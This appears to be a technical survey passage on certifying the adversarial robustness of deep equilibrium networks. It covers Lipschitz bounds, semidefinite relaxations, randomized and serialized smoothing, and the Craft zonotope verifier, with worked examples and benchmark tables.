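Lipschitz bounds work well here because opposite weights between two units cancel in dᵀWd. They can give a bound even when the embedded network has no box. One example is the matrix with rows (0, −2) and (2, 0), with the identity as activation. For inputs of radius β, the Lipschitz bound with m = 1 limits the state's movement to 1.41β, while the exact radius is 0.6β in each coordinate.

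### The price of changing norms

A cube of radius ε in n dimensions has corners at distance ε√n from its centre, so a Euclidean bound must cover a ball of radius ε√n to account for an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε. With two inputs, the radius grows by a factor of 1.41, which the example could tolerate. The factor is 28 for an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, and 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values.

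Suppose 784 hidden units each read one pixel, with U = I and W = (1 − m)I, and all are active. A change of up to ε in every pixel moves each state by at most ε/m, and the embedded network computes exactly this box. The Euclidean bound only limits the movement of the whole state vector to 28ε/m, which would allow a single unit to move that far. If the logits depend on only a few units, boxes therefore give much tighter bounds. If a logit difference depends equally on every pixel, converting from the ℓ∞ norm to the Euclidean norm doesn't loosen the bound, because the worst ℓ∞ perturbation points in the network's most sensitive direction.

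*Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions* (2021), which introduced NEMON, avoids the conversion by using contraction theory to prove the bound directly in the maximum norm.

Another line of work keeps the Euclidean norm and builds a Lipschitz bound into the weights. If the vector of logits has Lipschitz constant L and the correct class leads by τ, no perturbation shorter than τ/(√2L) can change the predicted class. The Lipschitz-bounded equilibrium network (LBEN) of Revay, Wang and Manchester guarantees a chosen L throughout training. Havens and colleagues show that any monDEQ with ‖U‖₂ ≤ m whose output is its hidden state can be rewritten as an LBEN with L = 1. Training can then continue without loosening this bound.

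### An equilibrium as a set of polynomial constraints

A Lipschitz bound compresses the whole network into one number. Chen, Lasserre and colleagues (2021), in *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification*, keep the full equilibrium equation. They use the fact that y = ReLU(a) holds exactly when

y(y − a) = 0, y ≥ a and y ≥ 0.

The product forces y to be either 0 or a, and the inequalities require it to be the larger of the two. With z substituted for y and Wz + Ux + b for a, these constraints describe every pair of an input and its equilibrium without any iteration. The allowed inputs satisfy (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ)² ≤ ε² for every pixel. For each rival class, the verifier must find the largest value of the rival's logit minus the correct class's logit. If all these maxima are negative, no allowed input is misclassified.

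Finding such a maximum is hard in general because of the products. Shor's relaxation replaces each product of two unknowns with a new unknown. If v is the vector (1, x, z), the matrix Y = vvᵀ contains all the products, and every constraint is linear in Y. The relaxation drops the requirement that Y have the form vvᵀ and requires only that Y have no negative eigenvalues. The result is a semidefinite program, for which solvers can find the global maximum. This maximum is never below the true one, so a negative value proves that the true maximum is also negative, apart from the solver's numerical error.

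For the one-unit model z = ReLU(−0.5z + x) with x in [1, 2], the relaxation recovers the exact range of z, [2/3, 4/3], whereas IBP returned [0, 2]. Let Q stand for z², P for xz and X for x². The product constraint becomes 1.5Q = P, the eigenvalue condition gives P² ≤ XQ, and the input constraint gives X ≤ 4. Together they imply 1.5Q ≤ 2√Q, so √Q is at most 4/3, and so is z. The lower bound z ≥ 2/3 follows from the inequality z ≥ −0.5z + x.

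For larger layers, the result is usually not exact, but it is never looser than the ‖U‖₂/m bound on the same logit difference, because every step of the Lipschitz proof also holds for the relaxed unknowns.

### Three semidefinite models

Chen and colleagues built three verifiers from these constraints.

- **The robustness model** is the one just described. It solves one program per rival class, so up to nine for each MNIST image.
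- **The Lipschitz model** also writes the slope of ReLU as a polynomial constraint and bounds the network's Lipschitz constant, in any chosen norm, over a ball that contains all the test images. One program serves every image.
- **The ellipsoid model** looks for the smallest ellipsoid in the space of logits that encloses all possible outputs. It solves one program per image and then checks whether the correct class wins throughout the ellipsoid.

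They tested a monDEQ with 87 hidden units and m = 20 on the first 100 MNIST test images. The table gives the percentage of images each method certified. The last column gives the percentage on which a gradient attack failed. No sound method can certify a higher percentage than this.

| Perturbation | ‖U‖₂/m | Lipschitz model | Ellipsoid model | Robustness model | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
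| ℓ2, ε = 0.1 | 91 | 91 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.01 | 0 | 24 | 92 | 99 | 99 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 82 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The zeros in the ‖U‖₂/m column for ℓ∞ are partly due to a loose conversion between norms. The formula gives a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of 4.80 for the logits, barely above the 4.67 from the Lipschitz model. For ℓ∞, Chen and colleagues report 824 for the formula and 109 for their model. They get 824 by multiplying the hidden state's bound by 28 and then by the largest absolute row sum of the output matrix, which adds a further factor of about six. If one converts only the input and keeps the Euclidean norm for the logits, an ℓ∞ change of ε moves the difference between two logits by at most √2 × 4.80 × 28ε, or 190ε. The Lipschitz model's test requires a lead of 2 × 109ε, or 218ε, so the formula applied this way would certify every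 image that the 1,500-second program certified, including the 24 at ε = 0.01.

The other two models give stronger evidence for semidefinite programming. At ε = 0.05, only the robustness model certified any images, and it still left 58 that were neither certified nor successfully attacked.

Chen and colleagues conclude that monDEQs are much more robust to ℓ2 than to ℓ∞ perturbations. Comparing the two at ε = 0.1 exaggerates the difference, because the ℓ∞ ball includes perturbations with up to 28 times the ℓ2 norm. They also contrast monDEQs with feedforward networks that are robust on MNIST at this radius, but how a network is trained matters at least as much as its type. Davydov and colleagues trained implicit networks on interval bounds and reached 83% certified accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 0.1.

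The method is slow. On a laptop, the ellipsoid model took about 500 seconds per image and the robustness model up to 1,350. At that rate, the full MNIST test set would take about five months. (Müller and colleagues later tested their zonotope verifier, Craft, against the robustness model.)

Matrix size is a harder limit. The robustness model's matrix has one row for each input and hidden unit, plus one more, for a total of 872 here. Chen and colleagues put their solver's limit at about 5,000 rows. A CIFAR-10 image takes 3,072 of them, leaving room for fewer than 2,000 hidden units. The Lipschitz model counts each input twice, so the inputs alone would exceed the limit. The models also apply only to ReLU networks, and Chen and colleagues restricted them to fully connected layers.

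### Random smoothing

Random smoothing builds a new classifier that adds random noise to the input many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent class. It does not use the equilibrium equation. Gao, Hou and colleagues applied random smoothing to DEQs in *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (2024), following the method that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019.

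Let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and let p be the probability that the network returns class A on a noisy copy of x. Moving x by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. For a given p, the shift hurts class A most if the network returns A on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. In that worst case the probability falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Class A keeps its majority as long as this exceeds one half, so the certified Euclidean radius is

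R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, for example, R is 0.64. The argument holds for any classifier, so W needs no special form. A program cannot compute p exactly, so it counts votes over a sample and uses a lower confidence bound. Gao and colleagues draw 10,000 noisy copies per image and allow a failure probability of 0.001, so the expected number of false certificates in a test set of 10,000 images is at most ten.

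Each noisy copy requires a full run of the fixed-point solver. A large multiscale DEQ, which computes features at several resolutions, took 12.9 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with 30 solver steps per copy. A smaller version took 88 seconds per image on ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger.

### Reusing earlier fixed points

Noisy copies of the same image have similar equilibria. Serialized random smoothing therefore starts the solver for each copy from the state found for an earlier copy instead of from zero. After a longer warm-up on the first batch, one to three solver steps per copy are usually enough.

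The shortcut means the votes are no longer independent. If the solver did nothing, it would return the first answer 10,000 times, and the vote would look unanimous. Gao and colleagues correct for this as follows.

1. Count the votes for class A from the shortened runs, N_A.
2. Pick a random subset of the copies and run the standard solver on them from zero.
3. From the copies in the subset that had voted for A, compute an upper confidence bound q on the share that the standard solver assigns to another class.
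4. Use (1 − q)N_A as the vote count and compute the radius as usual, splitting the failure probability between the two confidence bounds.

The check works despite the correlation because the subset is random. Once the shortened runs are finished, a fixed share of the votes for A is wrong, and we can estimate that share from a random subset, however the errors arose. With the stated confidence, the corrected count is then a lower bound on the number of votes for A that independent standard runs would have given.

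The next table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the large model with σ = 0.5, at several Euclidean radii.

| Solver | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 1 step | 28% | 19% | 13% | 5% | 1.06 |
| Standard, 30 steps | 67% | 55% | 45% | 23% | 12.89 |
| Serialized, 1 step | 63% | 53% | 45% | 22% | 1.79 |
| Serialized, 3 steps | 66% | 54% | 45% | 23% | 2.55 |

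Three serialized steps lose at most one percentage point of certified accuracy here and are five times as fast as the standard method. The sevenfold speed-up in the paper's abstract is for the one-step version, which loses up to four points. On ImageNet with σ = 1, three serialized steps certified 33% of images at radius 1, the same as 14 standard steps, in 27 seconds instead of 88. One step took 15 seconds and certified 32%.

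The results at larger radii are harder to accept. The paper calculates the largest possible radius using a subset of 1,000 copies. Even if the two solvers agree on all of them, q is 0.76%, so the estimate of p cannot exceed 0.9924 and the radius cannot exceed 2.43σ, or 1.21 for σ = 0.5. But Gao and colleagues give a maximum of 1.594 and report that three serialized steps certified 11% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.5. The ImageNet results at radii 2.5 and 3 also exceed the limit. Either the program differs from the printed formulas, or these entries lack the stated confidence. The radii in the table above are all below the limit.

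Gao and colleagues also compare their results with deterministic Euclidean certificates on CIFAR-10. At radius 1, an LBEN certifies 4% of images, and SLL, a feedforward design with a built-in Lipschitz constant, certifies 11%. Serialized smoothing certifies 23% in the main results and 25% in this comparison. A smoothed 110-layer residual network also certifies 23%, so the advantage probably comes from smoothing, not the equilibrium layer.

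The ranking changes for ℓ∞ perturbations. A Euclidean certificate would need a radius of 1.74 to cover the ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 used for CerDEQ. With σ = 1, the standard smoothed model certifies 15% of images at radius 1.5, and so at most 15% at 1.74, whereas the best CerDEQ model certifies 35% at 8/255. The smoothed model was not trained for ℓ∞ robustness, but the factor of 55 between the two radii would put it at a large disadvantage even if it had been.

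### What each certificate covers

| Method | Allowed change | Strength of the guarantee | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval fixed points | ℓ∞ | Deterministic | The exact fixed point |
| ‖U‖₂/m | ℓ2, or ℓ∞ after conversion | Deterministic | The exact fixed point of a monDEQ |
| Semidefinite models | ℓ2 or ℓ∞ | Deterministic | The exact fixed point of a ReLU monDEQ |
| Random smoothing | ℓ2 | 99.9% confidence per image | The majority vote over solver outputs |
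| Serialized smoothing | ℓ2 | 99.9% confidence per image, if the correction holds | The vote that the standard solver would give |

Random smoothing is the only one of these methods that covers the solver's output directly. A solver with a fixed starting point and a fixed number of steps is an ordinary function of its input, so smoothing can certify the vote over its predictions on noisy copies of an input, whether or not the solver has converged. This matters for DEQs without a monotone W. Yang, Pang and Liu (2022), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, found that such models trained on adversarial examples needed more solver steps to reach equilibrium and sometimes had no proper fixed point. A certificate for the exact fixed point would then guarantee little about the program in use. However, smoothing certifies the vote and not the original DEQ, so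 a user who wants the guarantee has to run the network on many noisy copies for every prediction.

One can extend a deterministic certificate for a monDEQ to the solver's computed answer. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (Li, Leong and Chaffey, 2026) considers a solver whose exact update shrinks distances by a factor r < 1 and whose computed steps each have an error of at most s. In the long run, the computed state stays within s/(1 − r) of the exact fixed point. The certificate also holds for the computed answer if the lead at the exact fixed point is large enough to absorb both this distance and the effect of the perturbation.

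Their main subject is a different perturbation, rounding weights to a few bits so that a network can run on cheaper hardware. If rounding changes W by ΔW, the monotonicity constant m falls by at most ‖ΔW‖₂, so the network keeps a unique equilibrium for every input as long as ‖ΔW‖₂ < m. The inner-product argument used for a change of input then shows that the equilibrium moves by at most ‖ΔW‖₂/(m − ‖ΔW‖₂) times its original norm.

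On an MNIST model with m = 0.227, rounding the weights to eight bits gave ‖ΔW‖₂ = 0.035, so the equilibrium moves by at most 18%. The actual movement was much smaller. The solver diverged at three and four bits and converged at five or more. Training with the rounding in place restored convergence at four bits. A robustness certificate for the original weights may not hold for the rounded ones, but the Lipschitz bound still holds with m − ‖ΔW‖₂ in place of m, which makes it 18% larger at eight bits if U is unchanged.

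Two other papers from 2026 also concern the computation more than the input. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (Sato and Iiduka, 2026) addresses the lack of a convergence guarantee in multiscale DEQs and the resulting long run times. Convergence alone does not certify a class. *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* (2026) proposes a continuation method, which follows a solution from an easy problem to the one of interest. In numerical continuation, "certified" usually means that the computed point provably lies near a true solution. Such a guarantee would help relate the solver's output to the true fixed point, but proving robustness would still require a bound over all allowed inputs.

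## Craft, a zonotope verifier for the set of fixed points

Craft is a verifier for monDEQs that bounds Z⋆, the set of fixed points for the allowed inputs. Like IBP, it iterates sets of states, but it uses zonotopes instead of boxes. Müller, Staab and colleagues (2021) first described it in *Effective Certification of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models*. Their 2023 paper on fixpoint iterators revises the method and applies it to an ordinary numerical program as well.

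### Why joining the states of a loop is too loose

A standard program analyser treats a solver like any other loop. The loop may stop after any pass, so the analyser computes one set that contains the state after every pass. It repeatedly pushes the current set through the loop body and joins the result with the old set, which means replacing both with a set that contains them. Once a pass adds nothing new, the set contains every state the loop can reach. Program analysts call this Kleene iteration.

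Including the solver's early states in the joined set can prevent the analyser from certifying a classifier's output. In the two-dimensional layer from the earlier sections, the output z₁ − z₂ must be positive for class 1. If the solver starts at (0, 0), the joined set contains that point, where the output is zero, so the analyser cannot certify class 1 even for a single, unperturbed input.

Practical analysers reduce the problem by joining only from the first pass at which the loop might stop. Müller and colleagues compared Craft with this improved version on a short program that computes 1/√x. The program starts from s = 1/8 and repeats

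s ← s + s(0.5h + 0.375h²), where h = 1 − xs²,

until s² is within 10⁻⁸ of 1/x. Both methods used zonotopes. The table gives the resulting bounds on √x.

| Method | x in [16, 20] | x in [16, 25] |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | [4, 4.472] | [4, 5] |
| Craft, fixed points | [3.983, 4.493] | [3.887, 5.104] |
| Craft, returned values | [3.982, 4.495] | [3.885, 5.106] |
| Kleene iteration | [3.738, 4.520] | [0, ∞) |

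Craft took 10 iterations on the first range and 18 on the second. Kleene iteration took 30 on the first and diverged on the second. The program returns a value slightly before it reaches the fixed point, so the third row widens the set for s by 10⁻⁴, which covers every value that passes the stopping test. This barely changes the bounds, so analysing the fixed points first and adding the solver's error afterwards loses little precision.

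### When a set must contain every fixed point

Because Craft doesn't use joins, it uses a containment check to tell when it has enclosed Z⋆. Let g(x, s) be one exact solver step from the state s with input x, and let g♯ be a sound version for sets, so that g♯(X, S) contains g(x, s) for every x in X and every s in S. Craft computes S′ = g♯(X, S) and checks whether S′ lies inside S. If it does, and the exact solver converges for every allowed input, S′ contains all of Z⋆.

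To prove this, take any allowed x and run the exact solver from any state in S′. That state is also in S, so the next one is in g♯(X, S), which is S′. The same holds at every later step, so the solver never leaves S′. It converges to z⋆(x), and S′ is closed, so z⋆(x) is in S′.

The proof doesn't depend on how Craft arrived at S, so a program may enlarge S or simplify its description before taking the step. *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) has a similar theorem for gradient descent, in which a fixed set of model weights encloses the optimal weights for every possible version of an uncertain dataset.

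One step can fail the test even when the iteration is contracting. A 45° rotation scaled by 0.9 sends a square of radius 1 to a tilted square that sticks out of it, but after two steps the square has radius 0.81 and fits inside. Müller and colleagues prove that the theorem also holds for sets several steps apart, so their program compares the current set with the ten most recent sets it has stored.

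Without the convergence condition, a containment test can accept a set that excludes the fixed point. Plain iteration of z = ReLU(−2z + 1) sends {0} to {1} and back to {0}, so {0} would pass a two-step containment test even though the only fixed point is 1/3.

### Steps after containment

The first set that passes the test is usually too loose to certify a class. Craft can tighten it with further solver steps without repeating the test, because an exact solver step for the input x leaves z⋆(x) unchanged. A sound step from a set that contains Z⋆ therefore returns another set that contains Z⋆, even if the new set isn't contained in the old one.

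The one-unit model z = ReLU(−0.5z + x), with x in [1, 2], shows what these steps can gain. IBP maps [0, 2] to itself, so more IBP steps achieve nothing. Now write the same set as z = 1 + ν and the input as x = 1.5 + 0.5ξ, where ν and ξ range over [−1, 1], and keep both unknowns. The next two states are

1 − 0.5ν + 0.5ξ and 1 + 0.25ν + 0.25ξ.

ReLU changes neither. The first still has the range [0, 2], but the second has [0.5, 1.5]. As the steps continue, the coefficient of ν goes to 0 and the coefficient of ξ goes to 1/3, which gives the exact range, [2/3, 4/3]. The containment test had to cover every combination of state and input, as if the input could change between steps. After the test, x can be treated as fixed.

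Craft may also change solvers once it has containment, within limits. It usually looks for containment with Peaceman-Rachford splitting, which is much less sensitive to the step size α than forward-backward splitting. This method carries a second vector u alongside z. Solving its equations at the fixed point gives

u⋆ = (1 − α)z⋆ + α(Wz⋆ + Ux + b),

so a set that contains u⋆ for one α may not contain it for another. Craft therefore has to keep α fixed for as long as it uses this solver.

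Craft can switch to forward-backward splitting at any point, because that method needs only z. The damped equation has the same solutions for every positive α, so Craft may choose a new α between 0 and 1 at each step, including values at which the exact solver would diverge. The 2021 version of the theorem still required an α at which the solver converges. A line search now picks the α that brings the image closest to certification, and the best value varies widely between images.

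Müller and colleagues rule out switching in the other direction, from forward-backward to Peaceman-Rachford splitting, because they would have no set for u⋆. The formula may offer a way around this, since u⋆ is exactly what a forward-backward step with the same α passes to ReLU. The proof for arbitrary α is specific to ReLU, so with another activation function Craft would need a new proof or have to keep to values of α at which the solver converges.

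### A zonotope plus a box

Craft describes a set of states by

z = Aν + diag(b)η + a,

where every entry of ν and η ranges independently over [−1, 1]. The vector a is the centre. Each column of A is an error that can move several coordinates together, while b gives each coordinate a further error of its own. Müller and colleagues call this a CH-Zonotope, and call it proper if A is square and invertible.

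As in affine arithmetic, affine steps are exact, and ReLU adds an independent error for each unit whose range crosses zero. The program stores these errors in b and, before the next affine step, appends diag(b) to A as extra columns.

Every step thus adds columns to A, and the program has to reduce their number from time to time. It chooses an invertible matrix Ã, writes each column of A as a combination of the columns of Ã, and adds up the absolute values of the coefficients:

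c = |Ã⁻¹A|1, A′ = Ã diag(c),

where 1 is the vector of ones. The new set contains the old one and has only as many columns as the state has coordinates. Lohner's method encloses a set in new axes in the same way. (The theorem as printed has diag(c)Ã, which scales the rows instead of the columns, but its proof has the correct order.)

For Ã, Craft uses the principal components of the columns of A, the perpendicular directions along which the errors are largest. This suits an equilibrium model because repeated multiplication by the same W tends to align the errors. Craft reduces the columns every three to five steps and recomputes the principal components every 30. With Peaceman-Rachford splitting, it has to reduce z and u together, because reducing them separately in the 2021 experiments lost the cancellation between them and prevented convergence.

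### The containment test

Deciding whether one zonotope lies inside another is co-NP-complete in general, so an efficient exact test is unlikely to exist. Craft uses a sufficient condition. Let the outer set have A, b and a, with A invertible, and let the inner set have A′, b′ and a′. The inner set lies inside the outer one if every entry of

|A⁻¹A′|1 + |A⁻¹ diag(d)|1

is at most 1, where d = max(0, |a′ − a| + b′ − b).

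The first term expresses the inner set's shared errors in the outer set's axes and measures how much of each axis is needed to cover them. The vector d is the part of the box error and the shift between the centres that the outer box b does not cover. The second term measures how much of each axis is needed to cover d. If the two terms together require no more than the full length of any axis, the outer set contains the inner set.

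Craft's test takes O(p³) time for a state of dimension p. A more general approximate test by Sadraddini and Tedrake takes O(p⁶). In 40 dimensions, the slower test averaged over 500 seconds per check, and Craft may need hundreds of checks for one image. Craft's test was more than 10,000 times faster. To measure how much precision it loses, Müller and colleagues enlarged the inner set until the slower test failed. On average, they could enlarge it by only 1.8%.

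The containment test can still fail when the outer set clearly contains the inner one. Suppose the outer set has b = 1 and A = 0.01I, which makes it a box of radius 1.01, and the inner set is a box of radius 0.9 written with A′ = 0.9I and b′ = 0. The first term is then 90 in every coordinate, so the test fails. This happens because the test cannot use b to cover errors in A′, although it can use A to cover errors in b′.

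### Enlarging a set so that it can shrink

Craft starts from a single state, the exact fixed point for the unperturbed input. The first few sets usually grow, because each step adds the effect of the input's uncertainty. If the sets approach their limit from the inside, no set lies inside an earlier one.

The remedy is to make the set larger on purpose. Whenever it reduces the columns, Craft uses

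c = (1 + w₁)|Ã⁻¹A|1 + w₂1

in place of the formula above. On most of the MNIST models, w₁ is 0.001 and w₂ is 0.01. The enlarged set extends beyond the limit, so the next step can pull it inwards and pass the test. This is sound because the theorem allows any S. Program analysts also enlarge sets, in a technique called widening, but they do it to stop a growing sequence from running forever.

### Craft on the two-dimensional layer

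With α = 0.1, one forward-backward step of the two-dimensional layer multiplies the state by the matrix with rows (0.5, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.5) and adds 0.1Ux. The output at x = (0.2, 0.5) is 0.0385, and each input varies by up to 0.05. Both units stay active throughout, so ReLU adds no error and we need to track only deviations from the fixed point. We use the original axes for Ã, which makes every reduced set a box.

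Without enlargement, the box radius follows r ← 0.6r + 0.01. Starting from zero, it keeps growing towards 0.025 (0.01, 0.016, 0.0196, ...), so containment never occurs.

With the usual enlargement, the initial point becomes a box of radius 0.01. One step increases the radius to 0.016, so the test fails. Reducing and enlarging again gives a box of radius 1.001 × 0.016 + 0.01 = 0.0260. The next step gives a set with radius 0.0256 in both coordinates, which lies inside that box. After this step, Craft keeps all the columns.

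| Set | Radius of z₁ and z₂ | Radius of z₁ − z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged box | 0.0260 | 0.0520 |
| One step later, containment | 0.0256 | 0.0360 |
| Two steps later | 0.0238 | 0.0285 |
| Three steps later | 0.0222 | 0.0251 |
| Limit | 0.0192 | 0.0231 |

The second row has almost the same bounds on each state as the first, but a much smaller output radius. If d₁ and d₂ are the deviations before the step, the states after it contain 0.5d₁ − 0.1d₂ and 0.1d₁ + 0.5d₂. Part of d₁ cancels in their difference, which is 0.4d₁ − 0.6d₂. The second input cancels completely because it raises both states equally.

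Craft first checks the output one step after containment, when its radius is 0.0285. The output is then at least 0.0385 − 0.0285 = 0.01, which certifies class 1. A program that replaced the set with a box after every step could not get the output radius below 0.05, so it would never certify the class.

### Certified images

Müller and colleagues trained seven monDEQs with m = 20 and no special measures for robustness, and ran Craft on the first 100 test images for each. The attack column counts the correctly classified images on which a strong gradient attack with 20 restarts failed. Times are averages over the correctly classified images.

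| Data and ε | Hidden layer | Correct | Attack failed | Certified | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.05 | 40 units | 99 | 70 | 36 | 17.2 |
| MNIST, 0.05 | 87 units | 99 | 75 | 30 | 15.8 |
| MNIST, 0.05 | 100 units | 96 | 73 | 24 | 13.2 |
| MNIST, 0.05 | 200 units | 99 | 80 | 26 | 14.0 |
| MNIST, 0.05 | Convolutional, 648 | 97 | 80 | 68 | 22.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 200 units | 63 | 36 | 22 | 16.8 |
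| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Convolutional, 800 | 55 | 32 | 29 | 41.1 |

Craft found a containing set for every image on every model, so no certificate is missing because it failed to enclose Z⋆. On the 87-unit network, 45 of the 100 images were neither certified nor successfully attacked. For the convolutional models, the number was only 12 on MNIST and 3 on CIFAR-10, even though these models have the most hidden units. Müller and colleagues found this surprising. One possible reason is that each unit in a convolutional layer reads only a small patch of its input, so fewer errors combine in it. With 100 images per model, differences of a few images mean little.

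Chen and colleagues tested their semidefinite robustness model on the 87-unit network. Müller and colleagues reran it on that network and on their own 40-unit network.

| Network | ε | Attack failed | Semidefinite, certified | Craft, certified | Semidefinite, seconds | Craft, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 units | 0.01 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 402 | 1.0 |
| 40 units | 0.02 | 95 | 88 | 94 | 358 | 8.8 |
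| 40 units | 0.05 | 70 | 18 | 36 | 196 | 17.2 |
| 40 units | 0.07 | 29 | 5 | 8 | 121 | 21.3 |
| 87 units | 0.01 | 99 | 98 | 99 | 1,388 | 1.4 |
| 87 units | 0.02 | 98 | 92 | 98 | 1,187 | 2.7 |
| 87 units | 0.05 | 75 | 24 | 30 | 600 | 15.8 |
| 87 units | 0.07 | 42 | 5 | 5 | 388 | 14.5 |

At ε = 0.1, neither method certified any image on either network.

Craft was much faster than the semidefinite method in every comparison. At ε = 0.05 on the 87-unit network, it was 38 times as fast. Part of this advantage may come from hardware, since Craft ran on a graphics card. The semidefinite method gets faster at larger radii, probably because it can stop at the first rival class it fails to rule out.

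Craft's advantage in precision is less uniform. Müller and colleagues claim that it certifies about 25% more images, based on its 30 against the other method's 24 at ε = 0.05. On the 40-unit network, Craft certified twice as many images at that radius, but on the 87-unit network the two methods tied at ε = 0.07.

Craft's results worsen sharply as the radius grows. On the 87-unit network, it certified every image that survived the attack at ε = 0.02, so tighter bounds could not have certified more. At ε = 0.05, it certified fewer than half of the surviving images. More units cross zero at a larger radius, and each one adds an error, which would explain much of the drop.

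### An aircraft-avoidance network

The image tests certify small neighbourhoods of individual inputs. For a network with few inputs, a verifier can cover the whole input space by dividing it into cells and certifying each one. Müller and colleagues did this for a horizontal collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They trained a monDEQ with 100 hidden units to replace a large lookup table of recommendations. The network takes the relative position and heading of another aircraft as input and recommends a weak or strong turn to either side, or no action.

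Craft certified a constant recommendation in cells that make up 82.8% of the relevant input region. Some of the remaining cells cannot be certified because they cross a decision boundary and so contain inputs with different recommendations. In a thin slice around a heading of −90°, Craft also left a small pocket uncertified inside a region otherwise certified as a strong right turn. Such a pocket may just be hard to verify, but it may also contain an error in the network, so it is worth inspecting.

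These certificates show that the network gives the same recommendation throughout a cell. A separate check is needed to determine whether that recommendation agrees with the table or keeps the aircraft apart.

### Which parts of Craft matter

Müller and colleagues switched off parts of Craft one at a time on the 87-unit network at ε = 0.05. In the table, PR stands for Peaceman-Rachford splitting and FB for forward-backward splitting.

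| Version | Containment found | Certified | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100 | 30 | 17.5 |
| Boxes only (A = 0) | 100 | 0 | 0.4 |
| No box part (b = 0) | 100 | 30 | 23.2 |
| PR throughout | 100 | 27 | 4.1 |
| FB throughout | 100 | 26 | 8.0 |
| No optimization of ReLU slopes | 100 | 24 | 7.8 |
| Final set must pass the containment test | 100 | 0 | 7.1 |
| No enlargement | 50 | 9 | 18.9 |

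With boxes alone, the iteration converged for all 100 images in under half a second each, yet Craft certified none of them. The boxes were sound and finite but too wide to separate the classes. Convergence also depends on the solver. In a similar test on the 40-unit network, boxes diverged quickly under forward-backward splitting and converged only under Peaceman-Rachford splitting.

The box part b lets containment work over a much wider range of α, though it does not increase the number of certificates here. Without it, Müller and colleagues could not find a suitable α for some combinations of solver and network, including forward-backward splitting on this network.

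Requiring the final set to pass the containment test also removed every certificate. Müller and colleagues explain that a step shrinks a set detectably only while the set is still fairly loose. The one-unit example suggests that certificates are also lost because a set that passes the test has to allow for an input that changes between comparisons. So the certificates depend on the steps taken after containment, and therefore on the proof that those steps need no further test.

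Craft can also tune the slopes of its linear bounds in those later steps. For a unit whose input range includes zero, any slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, and Craft adjusts the slopes by gradient descent over 40 unrolled solver steps. It does this only for images that are already close to certification. Without this tuning, Craft certified 24 images, the same number as the semidefinite method, so its lead at this radius depends on the tuning.

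The 26 certificates for forward-backward splitting are probably correct, but they lack a proof. Craft found containment only with values of α above 0.0125, the limit that the paper gives for guaranteed convergence, so the theorem does not apply. If one step maps a set into itself, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a fixed point in the set for each x, and a monDEQ has only one, so the set must contain it. But Craft compares sets several steps apart, and without convergence a cycle could pass that test, as {0} does in the earlier example.

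Reducing the number of columns barely loosened the final bounds. Müller and colleagues measured the effect by repeating the same solver steps with ordinary zonotopes, without reductions or containment tests. For images that Craft had failed to certify, the final bounds were practically identical, and the unreduced version would not have certified any of them either. On the 40-unit network, reducing the columns made the analysis almost five times as fast.

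### Why Craft is incomplete

Craft can fail to certify a robust image because the linear bounds for ReLU, the column reductions and the enlargement all add states that no input produces. It can remove much of this excess after containment, but each ReLU unit whose input range crosses zero adds error again at every step.

Containment can also fail. A monDEQ has a Lipschitz bound, so an exact iteration of sets would converge to a bounded set for every bounded set of inputs. But convergence doesn't guarantee that one set will lie inside an earlier one, and the test may miss containment when it occurs. The approximate iteration can diverge even where the exact one would converge, so the program stops if the set becomes 10⁹ wide in any direction. None of these failures occurred in the main experiments, but Müller and colleagues chose α and the amount of enlargement for each model by a coarse manual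 search, and new models may need the same.
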